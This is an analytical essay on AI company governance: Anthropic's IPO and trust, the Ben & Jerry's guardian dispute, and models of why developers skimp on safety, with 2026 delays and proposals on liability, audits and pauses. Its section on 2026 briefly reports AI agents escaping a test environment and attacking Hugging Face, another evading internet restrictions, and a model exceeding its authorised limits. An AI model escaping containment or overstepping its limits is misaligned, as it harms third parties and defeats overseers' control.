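Investors accepted these terms in November 2026. Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, above the marketed range of $70 to $78, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that companies including Google and Microsoft agreed to pay a further $26 billion for non-voting shares in a private sale.

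Reports of Anthropic's value differ mostly because they count different shares at different prices. According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, the final prospectus gives 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the sales, worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. Including options and similar rights brings the total to $1.5 trillion. At the first trade's price of $111.50, that larger number of shares would be worth about $2 trillion.

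Investors may be willing to pay for a mission, but the demand could also mean that they expect it to cost them little. An early version of the prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, warned of decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", but also described AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing". A buyer who believed the second statement could expect the guardians to reduce her returns only slightly. If she had expected a large reduction, she would have offered less for the shares, as in Jensen and Meckling's model.

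### Who can override or end the trust

Published accounts differ on details that determine how much power the trustees have. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that the trust appoints four of the seven directors and that the founders effectively control the other three appointments. thezvi, after a close reading of the registration statement, describes one of the trust's seats as a special case. If the trust needs someone else's agreement to fill that seat, it can be sure of only three directors, the same number as the founders, and the seventh director would decide any dispute between them. Anthropic says on the cover of the registration statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

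The trust can also be overruled or dissolved. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

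NPR reports that, after the listing, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, says in the same report that the founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees, and thezvi also says the two groups can together overrule the trust. These accounts would be consistent if the employees' Class E shares count in the vote.

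The shareholders' vote adds no protection if the founders' Class F share also counts, because seven founders who agree already have a majority. Otherwise, the founders need support from employees or investors. In either case, under NPR's terms, a single founder who refuses can keep the trust in place, and outside investors cannot end it by themselves.

This changes the argument that Fried and Reiter made in May 2026, before Anthropic published its registration statement. They described a "kill switch" that would let a super-majority of investors dismiss the trustees, and thought it might explain why Anthropic had avoided OpenAI's troubles. According to NPR, the trustees are now much safer from outside investors but depend on the founders' goodwill. For now, the founders probably have more say than the trustees in how much profit Anthropic gives up. thezvi expects the trust to take over only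 when enough founders have left.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter fear that guardians may do too much. They know of only one earlier company, Ben & Jerry's, where self-appointed guardians could override investors whose interests differed sharply from their own. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave some decisions to an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors and were responsible for the brand's integrity and its social mission, which covered causes such as sustainable farming. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance.

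The two sides kept their disputes private for twenty years. In 2008 the directors objected to closing a factory in Vermont, and they say Unilever kept it open for that reason.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors wanted to end sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, but Israeli law did not let Zinger stop selling there while he sold in Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to the announcement, over the directors' objections, that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.

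At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end the sales but instead helped make them permanent. The directors sued Unilever twice, and in 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and defeated their own purpose.

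The harm to investors is harder to measure than that account suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also reported disappointing results that month. A news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive left, but this was after a failed acquisition as well as the boycott. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

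The directors also won concessions for their cause, though they failed on the sale of ice cream. In a settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, although the two sides later fought over who should receive it. Unilever also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them.

They failed partly because they didn't control the assets. They could announce that the licence would end, but Unilever could still hand the licensee the business. A board that also controlled the assets could have carried out the boycott, whatever it cost the owners. The case is therefore better evidence against dividing control between guardians and investors than against guardians in general.

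### Whether guardians do too much or too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review's chapter on these companies, expects guardians to do too little, mainly because AI companies pay their staff largely in shares. Researchers grow richer when the share price rises, and they can leave a company that cannot build a model without them. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" and says a drift towards profit may be inevitable. Tallarita reached a similar conclusion in 2023 because AI companies need so much outside capital.

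Anthropic's listing has raised these stakes. According to NPR, its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, or nearly $44 million each on average. A 1 per cent fall in the share price would reduce the average holding by about $440,000, although most employees probably hold less than the average. If the company makes safety decisions that hurt its business, Tallarita expects the share price to react and private investors to then press the company to change course.

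Anthropic's voting rules may reduce this pressure a little. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity. The staff with the most say on special matters are therefore those who have pledged the most. But donors usually want their gifts to be large, so they still have a reason to care about the share price.

Both sides can cite the events at OpenAI in 2023. Fried and Reiter point out that the directors nearly wiped out the investors, and that many of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. The other side can cite how quickly the staff and Microsoft brought Altman back. Guardians can make both mistakes within a week if they make a drastic decision without enough support to sustain it.

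It is doubtful that the directors were choosing safety over profit. Fried and Reiter say the mission was apparently at least part of the directors' motive. But a law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the company's finances had not led to their decision to fire him. If the law firm is right, the episode shows how much power employees have over a board but is little evidence of how guardians trade profit against the mission.

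Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the unusual challenges of advanced AI. The best argument for it comes from Bebchuk and Tallarita, critics of the stakeholder view, who blamed incentives for directors' loyalty to shareholders. The trustees choose most of the directors but hold no shares, so they lack those incentives. The trust's designers nonetheless called it a modest experiment and defended the stockholders' power to override it as protection against trustees who go wrong.

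Guardians may also influence decisions without using their powers. A chief executive who knows that the board can stop a plan may never propose it, and nobody outside the company will hear about it. This makes guardians' successes harder to count than their failures. Ben & Jerry's went twenty years without an open conflict before its crisis. If the directors' account of the factory is right, they protected a town's jobs in that time.

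Fried and Reiter accept that governments have trouble regulating a technology that changes as fast as AI, and that society might gain from guardians inside the companies. They do not claim that OpenAI would be better without its own. But they expect few companies to install guardians voluntarily, and they doubt that one or two guarded companies would do much good if rivals took up the opportunities those companies gave up.

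### Whether benefiting society is more open-ended than profit

Fried and Reiter argue that a company cannot design incentives for its guardians because benefiting society, unlike maximising profit, is "inevitably open-ended". A goal can be open-ended in content, if people cannot agree on what counts as more of it, or in amount, if there is always more to get. Profit is fairly clear in content, since accountants can tell whether a firm made $10 million or $11 million, but it is unlimited in amount. Benefiting society is open-ended in both ways.

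Their argument depends only on the difference in content. A company can pay an executive 1 per cent of its profit but cannot pay a trustee 1 per cent of humanity's benefit, because nobody can measure that benefit. This does not show that managers who pursue profit know when to stop. A mission can even have a clearer stopping point than profit. A company set up to stop a known chemical leak would have finished its work when the leak stopped.

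A simple example shows how much discretion an unclear goal leaves to guardians. Suppose each month of safety testing delays a new model and costs the company $2 billion of profit. After m months, the expected harm to the public is 16/(1 + m) billion dollars. Guardians who treat a dollar of harm as equal to λ dollars of lost profit want to make

2m + 16λ/(1 + m)

as small as possible, so they wait for √(8λ) − 1 months.

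| Weight on harm (λ) | Months of testing | Profit given up | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 2 | 3 | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| 4½ | 5 | $10 billion | $2.7 billion |

Guardians could defend any of these delays as serving the public benefit, because neither company's mission sets how much weight to give harm relative to profit. Investors seeing a five-month delay could not tell whether the guardians cared a great deal about harm, had overestimated it, or enjoyed using their power. A goal of maximising profit has the same problem to a lesser degree, since nobody can quickly check a claim that a delay will increase profit in ten years.

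In this example, λ is infinite because OpenAI's directors may not consider profit on safety questions. More testing keeps reducing expected harm but never brings it to zero, so directors who wanted only to reduce harm would never stop testing. To stop, they must either count the good that the model would do, which is also part of the mission, or decide that some level of risk is low enough. Mission guardians therefore also need a stopping point, which the attorneys general did not set.

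### Companies without mission guardians

Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how easily owners can drop a stated public benefit when no guardian can stop them. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, the year he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI has since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX. According to The Straits Times, SpaceX's 2026 listing concentrated power in Musk's hands.

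Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so investors can replace its directors if they give up more profit than investors like. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains. He can therefore give up as much profit as he likes for the public's benefit, but nobody can make him. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

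Ordinary shareholders have little more power at Anthropic than at Meta. But a founder of Anthropic who wanted to put profit first would have to persuade at least three other founders to get control of the Class F share. According to NPR, she would have to persuade all six other founders to dissolve the trust.

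## Whether AI developers hold back when holding back costs money

The people who control an AI company can choose safety over profit, but they have financial reasons not to. Shareholders would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and a company that waits may lose customers to a rival.

### Why shareholders can ignore most of a catastrophe

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the public would gain from a $5 billion safeguard that removed the risk. But because of limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than the $1 trillion the company is worth. Their expected loss is therefore at most 0.1 per cent of that, or $1 billion, so directors who maximise shareholder value will not buy the safeguard.

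If p is the chance of an accident, H the harm it would do, W the value of the company and C the cost of the safeguard, the public gains when

C < p × H,

but the shareholders gain only when

C < p × (the smaller of H and W).

The gap between the two grows as accidents become rarer and larger.

| Chance of accident | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Most it can cost shareholders on average |
|---|---|---|---|
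| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | $100 trillion | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |

Shareholders who had to pay for as much of the harm as they could afford would want the safeguard in the first two cases and refuse it in the others. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, the safeguard would pay for itself only if the company were worth more than $5 trillion.

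In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the economist Steven Shavell argued that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the premium would cover harm they could not be made to pay for anyway.

Even the $1 billion may be too high, because victims may be unable to trace the harm to the company, or may wait decades for payment, as DuPont's did. But shareholders may own other companies that a catastrophe would ruin, and it would affect them personally, as it would everyone else. Directors who consider only the value of their own company ignore those losses.

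Limited liability matters less for the accidents that some people expect soonest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026), so its shareholders could lose as much as such an accident would cost. But Amodei expects the possible damage to grow as AI becomes more capable.

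The victims might still not collect the money, because most of Anthropic's market value depends on future sales. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by thezvi's account, and received roughly $79 billion more from the listing. Financial Express reports that it has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. After a disaster, suppliers and victims would claim the same money.

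### When a rival takes the business

Suppose two companies have equally good models ready to release, and two months of testing would make either model safer. If both wait, each loses a little revenue, but if only one waits, it loses many of its customers to the other.

| Profit to a company | Its rival waits | Its rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | $9 billion | $4 billion |
| It releases | $15 billion | $10 billion |

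Each company earns $6 billion more by releasing than by waiting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and earn $10 billion each. If both had waited, they would have earned $2 billion less in total, so waiting would have been better overall if the tests prevented more than $2 billion of harm to other people.

The example fits an industry in which customers switch easily and rivals are close behind. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by about four months on average, so a company that waits two months uses up half of that lead.

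A company with a larger lead loses less money by waiting, because its customers have no better product to switch to. Waiting also becomes more profitable if being careful wins customers. Suppose the more careful company takes v billion dollars of profit from the less careful one. A company that waits alone then earns 4 + v, and one that releases alone earns 15 − v. If v is above 6, each company earns more by waiting, whatever the other does.

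Amodei has long argued that AI companies can compete on responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers, but accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

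His mechanism should work best for precautions that customers and recruits can see and that protect the customers themselves. A bank will pay more for an AI agent that does not delete its files, but it has less reason to pay for tests that stop a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon.

Reputation also gives companies less reason to be careful when they share it. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If an accident at either company in the example would cost each of them $5 billion in lost trust, a precaution by one also protects the other. But the company paying for the precaution will ignore the other's $5 billion loss when deciding how much to spend.

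Competition can lead even a company that cares only about safety to release an AI system rather than wait. If its customers would move to a rival with weaker safeguards, waiting might increase the total harm. This argument is sound when the company knows what its rival will do. Companies seldom know this, so managers can use the argument to defend almost any release.

### What the companies did in 2026

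In February Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in the two-firm example would behave the same way, since a company with a lead loses less money by waiting. Anthropic still delayed models later, but the withdrawal showed how little a company's own policy binds it.

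Two months later Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners, after finding that it could exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer, quotes Amodei's later estimate that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

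If that estimate is right, the restriction cost more than any other delay of the year for which a company has described the loss. Purpose may explain it, since Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley says the trust and the founders agreed on the delay. But he adds in NPR's report that they "felt they were leading the pack". A company that cared only about money might also have held back a tool for hackers, because it feared lawsuits, angry governments and losing corporate customers.

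OpenAI had more obvious commercial reasons to stop. In July, about 1,200 of its agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and slowed other development. OpenAI stopped some training again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

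OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision may have contributed to OpenAI missing its revenue forecast that autumn. But businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the model was also a defective product. The Foundation's safety committee, which can block releases, may also have influenced the decision without blocking the release.

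Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He controls the company's votes, and no body charged with protecting a mission could have forced the delay on him. Meta did, however, have a reputation to repair after its settlement over children's safety. If Meta delays models too, a delay at OpenAI or Anthropic is weak evidence that that company's unusual structure caused it.

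Anthropic's most recent delay came in the autumn, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Without an incident, this delay is harder to explain as damage control than OpenAI's pauses.

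Delaying Anthropic's next model by six weeks might put off roughly $2.5 billion of revenue, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the company's value at its offering price. This estimate is rough and depends on the model adding $5.4 billion to quarterly revenue, as much as revenue rose between the second and third quarters. The loss would be larger if customers left for good, and smaller if Anthropic made up some of the time later.

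Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei described the delay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The rise is weak evidence of what investors think a delay costs, because they could already have read in the October prospectus that Anthropic had put off pretraining a model by more than a month. TechTrenches also points out that funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that day.

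### What Anthropic promised and what it told investors

In his September essay, Amodei called for slower progress throughout the industry but committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's. He wrote that limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and later with China. Anthropic took the same position in its prospectus, which, according to thezvi, shows that the company will not limit the pace of frontier development alone. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", TechCentral.ie reports.

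On listing day Amodei dropped the condition about rivals. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe and under human control, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The full statement is in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

The promise is broader than anything in the September essay but less exact. Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough, and it told investors that release decisions are judgement calls, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A delay of two weeks or two years could satisfy the promise. In an interview the same day, Amodei compared recent progress in AI to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and can now go at 200, and suggested driving at 90, which is still 50% faster than the old speed.

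Eleven days later, Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, on top of several dozen it has already moved. Diario TI reports that he presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also proposed legislation that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company.

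In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the voluntary wait is far too short. He considers a case in which AI improves itself through six more generations of models. Waits of 14 days per generation would total 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

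Anthropic therefore accepts a delay of 14 days without its rivals, but thinks the law should require 60 days of everyone. Its willingness to delay at all is hard to reconcile with the view that its warnings were only marketing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists that view among the readings of the September essay. If it were right, one would expect Anthropic to do nothing costly once it had sold its shares. But the shorter delay is also what one would expect of a company that fears losing business by waiting alone.

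Employees may push in the same direction as Amodei. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter on being able to pace frontier AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. This counts against the prediction that staff with valuable shares will press only for profit, although signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a fall in the share price.

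### What outside rules could add

A charter can allow directors to consider strangers' losses, but liability makes those losses a cost to the company whoever its directors are. A company that expects to pay in full for the harm it causes has the right incentive to prevent it, as long as the harm doesn't exceed the company's value. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for damage they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI regulations.

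Liability works badly for the $10 trillion accident because the company cannot pay. Courts could instead impose larger penalties for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. In the example, shareholders ignore $9 billion of the expected harm. If the same fault also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a minor accident, an extra $180 billion penalty for that accident would add the missing $9 billion to their expected costs. The company could pay this penalty, and would now buy the safeguard. But to set the penalty, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If its estimate were ten times too high, the penalty would be $1.8 trillion, more than the company is worth.

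Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for the risk before anything went wrong. If an insurer could cover the whole $10 trillion, it would charge at least $10 billion without the safeguard and very little with it, so the company would spend $5 billion on the safeguard to avoid the premium. But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion, which is roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. With $2 trillion of cover, a company worth $1 trillion would still face an expected cost of only about $3 billion, so it would not spend $5 billion on the safeguard. Insurers also have no past catastrophes to base premiums on. And as Shavell recognised, insurance can make people less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions.

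Audits would address that problem and let outsiders check what companies say about their own restraint. As TechTrenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run or will see the run begin. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent for his embedded evaluators. But unless the law guarantees evaluators access and the right to publish what they find, they depend on the company for both, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

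Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that auditors check how companies use their chips. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of a company's computing power used for research into more capable models from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers. They accept that companies could cheat a basic version of the scheme, but argue that further checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent. A slowdown might raise revenue at first, because the company could sell access to more of its chips, but the cost would come later, when its model was weaker than the one it could have built.

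Unlike audits, a limit that binds every company stops rivals from taking business from a company that waits, because they must wait too. Each company in the example then gives up $1 billion instead of $6 billion. Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed, in *Coordinated pausing*, that AI developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

Companies that arrange such a limit privately risk breaking antitrust law, since courts may treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. In September four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company over an alleged deal to slow down, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). A statute imposing the limit would remove this risk, but companies might support it for selfish reasons. If two companies each spend $8 billion on research just to keep up with the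 other, a rule that halves this spending saves each $4 billion.

Smaller companies fear that a limit would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, whose institute's model is about six months behind, told NPR in a report carried by WKAR that whoever had the best model when a freeze began would dominate the market. He is right about a freeze on everyone, but Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A smaller company could keep working while the leaders waited, and the rules might not apply to it until it caught up.

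A limit also leaves it to a government agency to decide how much risk is acceptable. Amodei would let regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't say what those levels should be. An agency that set them too low would keep medicines and tools from people who need them. If it set them too high, companies could point to its approval when something went wrong.

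American rules would not bind Chinese companies, and President Trump opposes a slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 if they could not follow American work so closely. They copy proven methods and train on the output of American models, so they would have less to learn from if American companies held back releases. ChinaTalk expects longer delays before release to leave the gap about the same. It expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.
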